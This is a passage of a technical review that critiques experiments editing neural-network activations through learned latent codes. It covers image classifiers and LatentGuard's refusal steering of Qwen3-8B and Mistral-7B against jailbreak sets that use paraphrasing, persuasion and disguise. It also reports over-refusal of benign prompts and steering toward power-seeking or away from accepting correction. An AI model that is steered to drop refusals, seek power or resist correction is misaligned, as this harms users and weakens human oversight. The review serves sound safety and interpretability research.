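The digit result is close to guaranteed, since the factor represents what the classifier predicts. Colour is a more useful comparison, but its factor has half as many latents. If every latent moves by a similar amount, the digit edit is about 1.4 times as long (√22/√11) before inversion, and inversion can stretch the two edits by different amounts. The classifier may also have discarded most of the colour information before this layer, in which case the colour result wouldn't be an example of information that is present but unused.

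A follow-up by the same group, *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020), provides evidence for that explanation. The group trained another network, SqueezeNet, on coloured digits and estimated how much of the variation in each property its activations explained. Between training steps 4,000 and 36,000, this share fell from 38.44% to 2.76% for background colour and rose from 2.57% to 36.08% for the digit.

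The follow-up did use a VAE and chose the image pairs using CelebA's attribute labels, but the VAE encoded photographs instead of a classifier's activations. An invertible network turned the VAE's latents into factors for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling. After each edit, the researchers decoded a new photograph, ran it through the face-recognition network FaceNet from the first layer, and measured how far FaceNet's vector for the face moved. The vector moved furthest for gender and glasses, and the researchers concluded that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put on glasses.

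Running the whole network guarantees that some image produces every activation, although the image may be odd. But the experiment then tests only the network's response to a changed photograph, not a particular activation. It also measures distances from the original photograph to the edited one, so they include the VAE's reconstruction error. This error affects the ranking of the six attributes less than the size of any one effect.

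The beard factor had no visible effect on female faces. Rombach and colleagues took this as a sign that their model had learned the right causal structure, in which gender determines whether a beard is possible. This is a problem for testing FaceNet, because the decoder didn't make the requested change. A small average effect for beards might then be due more to the decoder than to the face-recognition network.

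### Discrete VAEs and edits that flip the class (2021)

In *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) came closer to the full test by training a VAE on a classifier's activations and inserting the edited activations back into the network. They used no concept labels, which they considered too costly to collect. Their latents are binary, so an edit flips bits and they did not have to choose how far to move a latent.

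They trained a separate classifier for each of several CelebA attributes, including "smiling", "attractive" and "big lips". The VAE encoded the activation after the first of two fully connected layers, so only the final layer ran after an edit. There were therefore no later hidden units that an unrealistic activation could switch on, but the experiment also couldn't show how the earlier layers had produced their output.

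| Attribute | Accuracy, original activation | Accuracy, unedited reconstruction | Predictions unchanged by reconstruction | Predictions changed by flipping the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.10% | 91.80% | 98.08% | 98.86% |
| Attractive | 79.08% | 78.66% | 95.98% | 97.08% |
| Big lips | 85.20% | 80.33% | 89.70% | 92.13% |

The fourth column shows how often predictions change when activations pass through the VAE without an edit, a baseline that many later papers omit. For a "smiling" classifier, reconstruction alone changes about 2% of predictions and the edit changes almost 99%, so reconstruction error can't explain the effect. For "big lips", the reconstruction is worse and changes about 10% of predictions, still far below the 92% changed by the edit.

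But it isn't clear what these flips show about any concept. A VAE that reconstructs the activation well enough to preserve the prediction must store the predicted class in its bits, so flipping enough of them will probably reverse the prediction. The paper mentions a single flip in one place, but its results describe flipping the discrete representation, which may mean every bit. If the edit is chosen because it reverses the class, a high success rate mostly confirms that the VAE encodes the class.

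Gat and colleagues identified the concepts afterwards by training an image generator to draw a face from each decoded activation and comparing the drawings before and after the flip. Faces became older when the prediction changed from attractive to unattractive. Their skin colour changed when the "big lips" prediction flipped, and their gender changed when the "smiling" prediction flipped. An extra loss term encouraged the generator to depend on the same entries of the activation as the classifier's final layer, which raised the similarity between their patterns of dependence from 0.37–0.51 to 0.80–0.85.

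Even so, the generator has to fill in whatever the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a classifier uses only the shape of the mouth, and most smiling people in the dataset are women. Its activation might contain no information about gender, but a generator trained on that dataset would draw a smiling face as a woman's because that is the best guess. Flipping the activation would change the face to a man's, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses gender.

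In one check, Gat and colleagues deliberately trained one classifier on data where smiling faces were mostly women and another on data where they were mostly men. The drawings of smiling faces looked feminine for the first classifier and masculine for the second. This is the expected result if the classifiers learned the bias, but a generator trained on the same biased data could produce it on its own.

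They also used a separate image-editing program to change the suspected property in real photographs and reran the classifier. After an edit to apparent gender, one unsmiling face's smiling score rose from 0.05 to 0.58, and one smiling face's score fell from 0.82 to 0.03. This is better evidence that apparent gender affects the score, since it doesn't depend on the VAE or the generator. But it covers only a few photographs, and the program may have altered the mouth too.

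To confirm a concept's role with the VAE itself, an experimenter would have to reverse the order of the work by first using labelled faces to find a bit that tracks gender, then predicting its effect on the smiling score, and then flipping only that bit on new photographs. Flipping a different bit instead would show whether the effect is specific to gender.

### What the designs have in common

| Study | Network used for the edit | Supervision for concepts | What the experimenter inserted |
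|---|---|---|---|
| Harradon and colleagues (2018) | Autoencoder, not a VAE | None | Activation |
| Yang and colleagues (2019) | Autoencoder, not a VAE | None | Activation |
| Esser and colleagues (2020) | Invertible network | Image pairs or sketches | Activation |
| Rombach and colleagues (2020) | VAE on images plus invertible network | Attribute labels, used to form pairs | Image |
| Gat and colleagues (2021) | Discrete VAE | None | Activation |

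These experiments show that edits made in a learned code can change a trained classifier's output, and that some edits change it far more than others. Outlines and feet had very different effects in the pedestrian network, as did digits and colours in the digit classifier. The experiments give weaker evidence that the names attached to the edits are accurate. In later work on language models, Shu and colleagues combined supervised latents, a VAE and the step of inserting decoded edits into the network's activations.

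None of the five papers includes, in its main results, random edits of the same size as the edits it studies. They also do not re-encode the inserted activation to check that the requested change occurred, or measure how far edited activations are from real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for a previously studied classifier, but they compared only one feature.

More recent image work mostly uses sparse autoencoders. *SALVE* (2025) fits them to the final activations of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, uses class labels afterwards to find the features typical of each class, and then edits the classifier's weights.

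*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with partly or wholly random ones. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, a trained sparse autoencoder scored 0.720 on a test of causal editing. One with a frozen decoder scored 0.562, even though it explained only 43% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained one. The paper also compares trained and random autoencoders on the image model CLIP by displaying the pictures that activate each feature. Some trained features showed clearer concepts at two of the four layers, but many remained ambiguous at the other two. In the older experiments, Harradon and colleagues and Gat and colleagues named their concepts by looking at pictures, without a random autoencoder for comparison.

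## Experiments on refusal in language models

Shu and colleagues designed LatentGuard to make a language model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They published refusal rates for many layers and edit sizes, so we can also check whether refusals change as the labels predict.

### Training and editing

The method has three stages. Shu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on answers that include reasoning, some of which refuse an attack while others answer an ordinary question. They then trained the VAE, with its 52 supervised and 2,000 residual latents, on the fine-tuned model's MLP activations. (Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each part adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer.)

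The third stage is a replacement edit that sets each chosen latent to a positive or negative multiple of a strength α. One version amplifies latents for attacks, which should increase refusals, and the other reinforces latents for benign prompts, which should reduce them.

The edit replaces the activation of a single MLP, so the contributions of attention and the other layers still reach the output. The model may therefore produce fluent text even if the reconstruction is poor.

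It is hard to tell from the training figures how good the reconstruction was. The reconstruction loss fell below 0.1, but a decoder that always returned the average activation would have a loss equal to the activations' variance, which could also be below 0.1. The KL term stayed below 1, which is unremarkable if it is an average per latent. If it is the total for all 2,052 latents, they carry less than 1.44 bits of information about the activation, enough to distinguish only two or three kinds of prompt.

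The label figures are also easier to reach than they look. Shu and colleagues report a label loss of about 0.3 and edited only latents with an accuracy above 90%. Suppose 9% of prompts have a certain label, and its latent gives every prompt a probability of 0.09. That latent is right 91% of the time, and its average loss is

−0.09 · ln 0.09 − 0.91 · ln 0.91 ≈ 0.30,

although it can't tell any two prompts apart. With 30 prompt categories and 21 attack strategies, many of the labels are probably at least this rare.

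### Refusals before and after the edit

Shu and colleagues tested benign prompts and four sets of harmful ones. One set, AdvBench, is a published collection of plainly harmful requests. The other three use adaptive paraphrasing, persuasion (PAP) or disguise (DRA) to get past a model's defences. The researchers counted refusals with an automated classifier.

| Refusal rate (%) | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B, with VAE edit | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, with VAE edit |
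|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench | 3.9 | 98.4 | 100 | 3.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 2.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Persuasion | 0.7 | 79.0 | 92.2 | 0.7 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| Disguise | 0.0 | 91.4 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the refusals of harmful prompts. For Qwen on persuasion attacks, fine-tuning raised the refusal rate by 78.3 percentage points, and the VAE edit added another 13.2. The edit's largest effect was to undo a side effect of fine-tuning, which had raised one model's refusal rate on benign prompts from 0% to 41.4%.

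Shu and colleagues describe the gains as statistically significant. Each rate is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation below 10%. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 8 points. The fall in benign refusals is five times that size, but the 3.3-point rise on adaptive attacks is less than half of it. The smaller gains are convincing only if the standard deviations were well below 10 points.

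A higher refusal rate doesn't always mean safer answers. Shu and colleagues had the language model Claude score the safety of each response from 0 to 1. On disguised requests, the original Mistral model refused none and scored 0.92. After fine-tuning, it refused 85.9% and scored 0.78. With the VAE edit, it refused 99.2% and scored 0.90.

### Refusals at each layer and strength

For Qwen, Shu and colleagues also published heatmaps covering eight layers, from 11 to 25, and nine strengths, from 0 to 20. The strength-0 column is especially informative because it shows results when the activation passes through the autoencoder without any latent being pushed towards a label.

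Without the VAE, the fine-tuned model refused 41% of benign prompts. With the VAE at strength 0, it refused 12% on average, and between 4% and 31% depending on the layer. So the refusal rate fell by about 30 points before the experimenters had reinforced any benign latent. At layer 13, which they mark as the best for benign prompts, it fell by 37 points.

This drop has two possible causes. Under the stated rule, strength 0 sets the chosen latents to zero, which may remove a false alarm that the fine-tuned model was responding to. But the edit also replaces the original activation with a reconstruction, which may have lost whatever caused the refusals. Inserting the unedited reconstruction at each layer would show which cause was responsible. If benign refusals at layer 13 still fell to about 4%, zeroing the labelled latents would have contributed almost nothing to the improvement, whereas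 refusals near 41% would mean that zeroing them caused it.

If the software added the strength to each latent instead of setting the latent to it, strength 0 would be the unedited reconstruction, and most of the benign improvement would come from the autoencoder alone. Shu and colleagues did not release their code or models because of possible misuse, so outsiders can't check which the software did.

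The labels are less credible at larger strengths. Reinforcing the benign latents reduced refusals, as expected, and by strength 20 the refusal rate on benign prompts was at most 2% at every layer. Amplifying the attack latents should have increased refusals, but on the attack prompts it mostly reduced them. This mismatch is clearest at layer 17.

| Refusal rate at layer 17 (%) | No VAE | α = 0 | α = 2.5 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
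|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 41 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 94 | 95 | 98 | 95 | 85 | 48 |
| Persuasion | 79 | 64 | 61 | 50 | 41 | 27 |
| Disguise | 91 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 91 |

On adaptive attacks, the refusal rate rose to 98% at strength 2.5 and then fell to 48% at strength 20. It never rose on persuasion attacks. The refusal rate was lower at strength 20 than at strength 0 in 21 of the 24 combinations of layer and attack set.

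Two edits that were predicted to have opposite effects therefore had the same effect at high strengths. The simplest explanation is that any large enough edit to these activations makes the model refuse less, whatever its label. Strength 20 puts the edited latents far outside their natural range. The fall in benign refusals at high strengths is then weak evidence for the benign label, because random edits of the same size might produce it too.

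An effect of the label should be easier to see at moderate strengths. Shu and colleagues recommend a strength of 2.5 for attacks. Both that edit and the strength-0 edit pass through the autoencoder, so comparing them isolates the effect of the push along the latents. Refusals of attack prompts rose in 8 of the 24 cases, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 7. On average they fell by 0.2 points. On benign prompts, the same increase in strength lowered refusals at six of the eight layers. The average fall across all eight layers was 2.75 points, and nearly half of it came from layer 11, where refusals fell from 31% to 21%. So at this strength the benign latents have some effect in the predicted direction, while the attack latents have no consistent effect.

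### The choice of settings

The gains on attacks in the main results come from the best cells of these heatmaps. The refusal rates of 97.7% on adaptive attacks and 99.2% on disguised ones come from layer 17 at strength 2.5, and the 92.2% on persuasion comes from layer 23 at the same strength. Because the same results were used to choose these settings and to report their success, the rates are probably higher than they would be on new prompts. Across all the attack heatmaps, the refusal rate was clearly higher than without the VAE in only 63 of 216 cells.

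The best results also come from different combinations of layer and strength, and none of the 72 combinations clearly raised refusals on all three attack sets. At layer 17 and strength 2.5, the model refused 61% of persuasion attacks, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model without the VAE. At layer 23 and the same strength, it refused 88% of adaptive attacks and 88% of disguised attacks, both below the rates without the VAE.

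One setting, however, looks useful in practice. At layer 13 and strength 5, the model refused no benign prompts, and it refused 94% of adaptive attacks (the same as without the VAE), 95% of disguised attacks and 83% of persuasion attacks. At the settings in the main results, fluency scores rose or stayed within 0.02 of their earlier values. For someone who wants a less over-cautious model, it doesn't much matter whether the improvement comes from a latent or from reconstruction, as long as it holds on new prompts. If benign prompts and attacks received different versions of the edit, the system would also need a reliable way to choose which version to apply.

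But the same setting is poor evidence about what the latents mean, because changing the strength had little effect. With strength 0 at layer 13, the four rates were 4%, 91%, 95% and 83%. Raising the strength to 5 changed the benign and adaptive rates by 4 and 3 points and did not change the other two.

The experiment would also be more informative if it edited one latent at a time. Shu and colleagues amplify attack-related latents as a group, so a rise in refusals wouldn't show whether any single latent, such as the one for violence, had an effect by itself. They could test this by amplifying the violence latent on prompts about violence and on prompts about fraud, and checking whether refusals rise more on the violence prompts.

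### What a change in refusals could mean

Shu and colleagues publish two pairs of responses from before and after an edit, and both pairs fit more than one explanation. In the benign example, the user asked for the structure of an atom. The fine-tuned model continued the user's message with a made-up request for dangerous medical instructions, then refused that request. After the edit, it answered the question about atoms. The edit could have caused this by stopping the model from extending the user's message, without changing how the model represents the harmfulness of the original question. Reading the transcripts would show how many of the benign refusals began this way.

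The other prompt asks, in the language of accident prevention, what causes elderly people to fall on stairs. The fine-tuned model accepted it as a genuine safety question. The edited model refused and described the prompt as a disguised attempt to cause harm. The edit may have changed the model's judgment of the prompt, or it may only have made "refuse" more likely than "accept". Both responses give the verdict before the reasons, so the second kind of edit would probably lead to a similar explanation.

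Another difficulty is that the labels describe prompts, while the experiment measures responses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that language models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it. Its detector, also called Latent Guard but a different method, uses only the harmfulness representation. It works especially well on persuasive attacks and on harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. In such cases, the model represents the prompt's harmfulness correctly but responds wrongly. A supervised latent could likewise encode the "benign" label correctly for every prompt and still have little influence on refusals, if the assumed link between the label and the output does not hold.

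To help with several of these problems, Shu and colleagues could also amplify an attack latent on harmless prompts and compare the refusal rate with the rate at strength 0. Large edits seem to lower refusals in this model, so general damage would be unlikely to explain a rise. The reasons given for refusing should also fit the latent, so a model edited with the violence latent should object to violence and not to some other danger.

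### Refusal experiments with sparse autoencoders

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the original model's benchmark performance with that of a model running on unedited reconstructions. The main LatentGuard results lack this control.

The edit then holds a feature at a chosen value, and higher values increased refusals of unsafe prompts, as predicted. They also increased refusals of safe prompts and lowered benchmark scores. This is better evidence of a link to refusal than the LatentGuard heatmaps provide, because refusals rise with the size of the edit. But the increase in refusals of safe prompts suggests that the feature promotes refusal in general and doesn't help the model tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. Of the two features compared, one preserved benchmark performance better for the same improvement in refusals.

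*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an edit with almost the same form as LatentGuard's at strength 0. The edit encodes an activation, sets selected refusal latents to zero, decodes, and replaces the original activation with the result. Separate steering experiments add the average decoder direction of those latents, and compare this with adding the average direction of an equal number of randomly chosen latents and with adding random directions in the activation space. Random latents would be a useful comparison for LatentGuard too, because if zeroing 20 random residual latents at layer 13 also removed most benign refusals, the labels would be irrelevant to the result.

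### Other label-trained autoencoders in language models

No later study appears to have decoded a supervised VAE's latents into a language model, and LatentGuard appears to have no published replication. A few related methods share some of its parts. *Curveball Steering* trains several VAEs on the same activations from different random starting points to estimate where the decoder is uncertain, but it uses no labels. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels. It trains a discrete autoencoder on the activations of each attention head or layer and measures how well the codes separate responses that show a behaviour from those that don't. These scores determine which parts of the model to steer and how strongly. Because *REAL* uses the autoencoder to locate an edit, the method's success doesn't test what a decoded latent does.

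The most complete set of controls comes from an earlier autoencoder that is not variational. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, trained it on the activations of language models given truthful and untruthful answers to the same questions. One encoder produces latents s for truthfulness and another produces latents w for the rest of the meaning. If δ is the average s for truthful answers minus the average s for untruthful ones, the edit is

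h' = h + α[D(s + δ, w) − D(s − δ, w)].

They applied this form of difference edit at the ten attention or MLP modules where the truthfulness latents best separated the two kinds of answer.

Training also included edited latents. It combined the w of a truthful answer with the s of an untruthful one, and a swapping loss penalised any difference between the decoded result and the activation of the untruthful answer. The labels therefore shape the decoder directly, unlike in LatentGuard. Llama-2-7B-Chat correctly answered 34.64% of multiple-choice questions on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA. The edit raised this to 54.22%, but only to 45.41% when the researchers trained the autoencoder without the swapping loss.

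Reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 15.54%. Random directions in the truthfulness latents gave 35.04% and directions perpendicular to δ gave 34.88%, each averaged over five runs. Steering along the labeled direction therefore moved accuracy both ways, as the label implies, while arbitrary directions barely changed it. However, these controls may be too easy to beat. Training made the decoder respond strongly to differences between truthful and untruthful answers, so a random step in the latents may decode to a much smaller change in the activation. Comparing directions with decoded changes of the same size would settle this.

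The evidence that the latents represent truthfulness in general is weaker. With the same autoencoder, accuracy rose from 54.90% to 59.60% on the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions, but only from 66.75% to 66.79% on another, TriviaQA, and by at most 1.2 points on three sets of factual text. Zhang, Yu and Feng point out that the edit can't supply knowledge the model lacks, which would limit these gains. The gains may also be limited because the latents partly capture something specific to TruthfulQA, such as the difference between cautious and confident answers.

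*AlignSAE* tests a more exact prediction than "more refusals" or "more truthful answers". Its supervised slots stand for relations such as a person's birth city or university, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 answers questions about invented people. Swapping the active slot for another should make the model give the corresponding fact about the same person, and it did in 94.8% of cases. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce the right university for a particular person, so this result is much harder to explain as damage than a change in refusal rate is.

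The autoencoder's training may have made this easier, because one of its losses rewards concept slots that let a separate predictor produce the correct answer. *AlignSAE* also cautions that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the supervised training and doesn't necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

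## Experiments that measure and limit unrealistic activations

LatentGuard's largest edits were meant to raise refusals of attack prompts but mostly lowered them. The decoded activations may have been unlike any the model normally produces, but refusal rates alone can't confirm this. Researchers have measured how far other kinds of edits move a language model's activations from natural ones, and some have trained models of natural activations to limit that shift. None of these studies edited the latents of a supervised VAE, so we can only infer how their findings apply to one.

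### Comparing an edit with natural variation

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies where a language model's stated confidence in an answer comes from. The main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers took the difference between the average activations on 25 very confident and 25 very unconfident trials. They scaled this difference to 3% of an activation's usual length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. The edit raised or lowered the stated confidence when applied at the line break just after the answer, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, but had no effect at the next token.

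The edited activations were tested for realism by comparing two measures with the natural variation among 3,000 trials. The cosine similarity between the original and edited activations measures the change in direction, and the ratio of their lengths measures the change in size.

| Position (layer 25) | Measure | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Natural range (5th–95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
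| Line break after the answer | Cosine | 0.999 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Line break after the answer | Length ratio | 0.96–1.04 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Next token (control) | Cosine | 0.998–0.999 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Next token (control) | Length ratio | 0.96–1.04 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all the edits stayed within the natural range. The lengths did, as did the cosines at strength 2, but at strength 5 every cosine was below the 5th percentile. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, and 0.992 to about 7, so the larger edit turned the activation roughly twice as far.

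The control position gives better evidence. Edits of the same strengths at the next token moved its activation about as far without changing the stated confidence, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The edits at the line break could still act through a hidden pathway, because later layers may use the two positions differently.

Cosines this close to 1 also mean the check can detect little. If activations for different questions have a cosine of 0.998, they share nearly all of each vector, and any difference between confident and unconfident answers is in the small remainder. An experimenter with a supervised VAE should probably subtract the average activation before computing the cosine, so that it compares only the remainders.

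Some activations pass the check even though there is good reason to think they are unnatural. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation with an average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident trials. They warn that this average doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". Yet the average had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original activation and a length ratio of 0.995. The output of a VAE decoder that blends two classes could pass just as easily.

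Grant and colleagues' three-unit circuit gives an even clearer case, because the edit that switched on its hidden pathway looks ordinary by both cosine and length ratio. The edit changed (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.76, while the maximum between any two of the circuit's natural activations is 0.71. Their length ratio is 1.32, which is within the range of 0.71 to 1.41 for natural pairs.

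A more demanding test examines how the network responds to small changes around an activation. GPT-2's own activations are usually surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Matching the statistics and geometry of the latents in real activations made the artificial ones more realistic, but they still had no plateaus. An experimenter could run the same test on a decoded activation, D(z'), by adding small random changes to it and to a real activation and comparing how quickly the outputs change. If only the real one has a plateau, the decoded activation lacks something that affects the later layers. Plateaus around both would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the decoded activation is natural.

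### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Reconstruction error can also make a replacement edit unrealistic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early finding that inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions harmed a language model's predictions more than random errors of the same size as the reconstruction errors did. The model therefore seemed unusually sensitive to the autoencoder's errors.

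Later work suggests that the autoencoder's errors seemed to have an abnormally large effect partly because they were compared with random errors. A random error is spread evenly over hundreds of directions, including many in which natural activations hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used more realistic comparisons, such as moving an activation towards another real one or adding random changes with the same correlations as real activations. These generally changed the output of GPT-2 small more than evenly spread errors did, and the effect of the autoencoder's errors no longer looked abnormally large beside them. The result rests mainly on the average KL divergence, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

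If the matched control in a test of a supervised latent is a direction chosen uniformly at random, the latent may beat it merely because its edit follows directions in which natural activations vary. A fairer control would be a random edit of the same length, drawn to have the same correlations as natural activations.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly. If a VAE's errors are similarly predictable, they will depend on the prompt and possibly on its label. For example, the VAE might reconstruct attack prompts worse than benign ones. An experimenter should therefore compare each edit with the unedited reconstruction of the same prompt, not with an average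 over all prompts.

### Straight and curved paths

Moving in a straight line between two natural activations can produce unnatural ones if the natural activations lie along a curve. The clearest demonstration is in *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), which prompts Llama-3.2-1B with long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution, so the experimenter knows which mean and spread to expect.

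One experiment used final-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and lists with a mean of 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, to try to steer the model from 300 to 500. Adding half the difference between the two groups' average activations produced the right mean but a much wider distribution. Following a smooth curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. The paper plots both results but gives no summary numbers. No hidden units remain after the final layer, so the wider distribution shows that a straight edit can have side effects even without a hidden pathway.

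A wide distribution can still be natural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's own predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight edit may have produced something like the model's normal state of uncertainty. It still failed as an edit of the mean alone, which the experimenters could see because they knew what the spread should be. A test of a supervised latent would also benefit from a second property that the edit should leave unchanged and that the experimenter can measure exactly.

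*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes the same comparison with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Edits along a curve fitted to the activations kept outputs close to the model's natural ones, while edits along a straight line produced outputs far from them. But the baselines in the next study, by another group, show almost no difference between the two methods on weekdays.

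#### Geometry-aware autoencoders

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder to make the distance between the latents of two activations match the difference between the output probabilities that follow from them. An optimiser then places points between the average activations of two classes to make the path as short as possible, measured in these latents. In the main results, it places the points directly in activation space without using the decoder, so the experiment tests the geometry learned by the encoder.

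The test used layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The baselines were a straight line and a curve through the labelled class averages. The first three result columns give the average distance from natural outputs along the path, so lower is better. The last two give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, which was the same for both baselines.

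| Task (classes) | Distance, straight | Distance, labelled curve | Distance, learned path | Target probability, baselines | Target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months (12) | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters (22) | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages (about 91) | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

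The learned path gave more natural outputs than the baselines on the two small tasks and less natural ones on the two large tasks. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines did well on the large tasks partly because they had little effect on the model, which already gives natural outputs without intervention.

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The learned path replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the baselines change only a 64-dimensional part. Since every path ends at the average activation for the target class, the learned path's higher target probability at the end probably comes from replacing more of the activation, not from the shape of the path. Versions of the autoencoder confined to the same 64 dimensions had no more effect than the straight line. The paper lists the missing control, a straight line that replaces the whole activation,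 as a next step.

For weekdays, they also checked the encoder by calculating the exact effect of each change on the output, which is far slower. The exact and learned paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This would be more persuasive if we knew how far both paths were from the straight line between those endpoints, because two paths that stay close to that line will also be close to each other.

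For a supervised VAE, the results suggest that how much of the original activation an edit replaces can matter more than the path it follows. These results come from an encoder trained on the model's outputs. Training a supervised VAE the same way might improve its edits, but, as with the alignment maps, successful edits would then be weaker evidence about what the latent means.

#### Curveball steering

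*Curveball Steering* uses its VAEs only to measure geometry. It finds the shortest path between two latents, measuring length through the VAEs' decoders. Distances count as longer where the decoders disagree, so the path tends to avoid regions with little data. The paper divides the path's length by the straight-line distance between the two latents, for 500 random pairs per concept. It interprets ratios well above 1 as evidence that activation space is curved.

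The ratio of a path's length in the activations to its length in the latents can't separate curvature from scale. Suppose a decoder multiplies every latent by 3. Its output is flat, but the ratio is 3. Dividing the decoded path's length by the straight-line distance between its endpoints would give 1, as it should. Disagreement between decoders seems more useful for testing a supervised VAE. If several VAEs trained on the same data decode the same edit into very different activations, the edit has probably entered a region that the data don't constrain.

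Curveball edits activations using polynomial kernel PCA, which describes each activation with a few curved coordinates. It changes these coordinates, converts them back to an activation and adds the error from converting the original activation to coordinates and back. This is a difference edit with a nonlinear decoder, so the results are fairly direct evidence about such edits.

The paper compares Curveball with adding the difference between class averages, at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows show the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that displays the behaviour. The remaining rows show the increase in a language-model judge's score out of 100.

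| Behaviour or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

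Curveball did better than the straight edit in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In open-ended writing, it did better in three, worse in four and equally well in one. On rudeness in Llama, the straight edit was far stronger. The multiple-choice figures are the largest effects found for each method, so the two methods may have made changes of very different sizes.

These results measure only behaviour, so they also don't show that Curveball's activations were more natural. The paper measured how far edits moved from the data using artificial points on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Curveball's edits stayed about three times closer to the data than straight ones when the surface was strongly curved, but the two methods performed similarly when it was nearly flat. A nonlinear decoder may give a supervised VAE the same advantage, but only if the activations for its label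 are strongly curved and the decoder has learned the curve.

### Repairing edited activations

Stronger edits usually make a model's text worse. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs of completions that differ in a concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. As the edit grew, the model's preference for the completion with the concept rose steadily and then levelled off. The total probability of the two completions was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction.

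Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to activations leaving their natural region. Their formulas fit the curves well, but the researchers assume this explanation and don't measure how far the activations are from that region. The total probability of two particular reviews also falls if the model starts writing a different, fluent review.

#### A diffusion model of activations

If unnatural activations are the cause, moving them back towards natural ones should help. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models for this purpose on one billion activations from web text, taken from layer 7 of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and layer 15 of one with 8 billion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. To repair an edited activation h', it mixes the activation with an equal amount of random noise,

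½h' + ½ε,

and removes the noise in 20 small steps. It fills in what the noise has hidden with whatever is typical of real activations.

Luo and colleagues checked the models using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and correlations of two sets of activations (lower is better). They also inserted reconstructed activations into the larger model and recorded how much its prediction loss rose.

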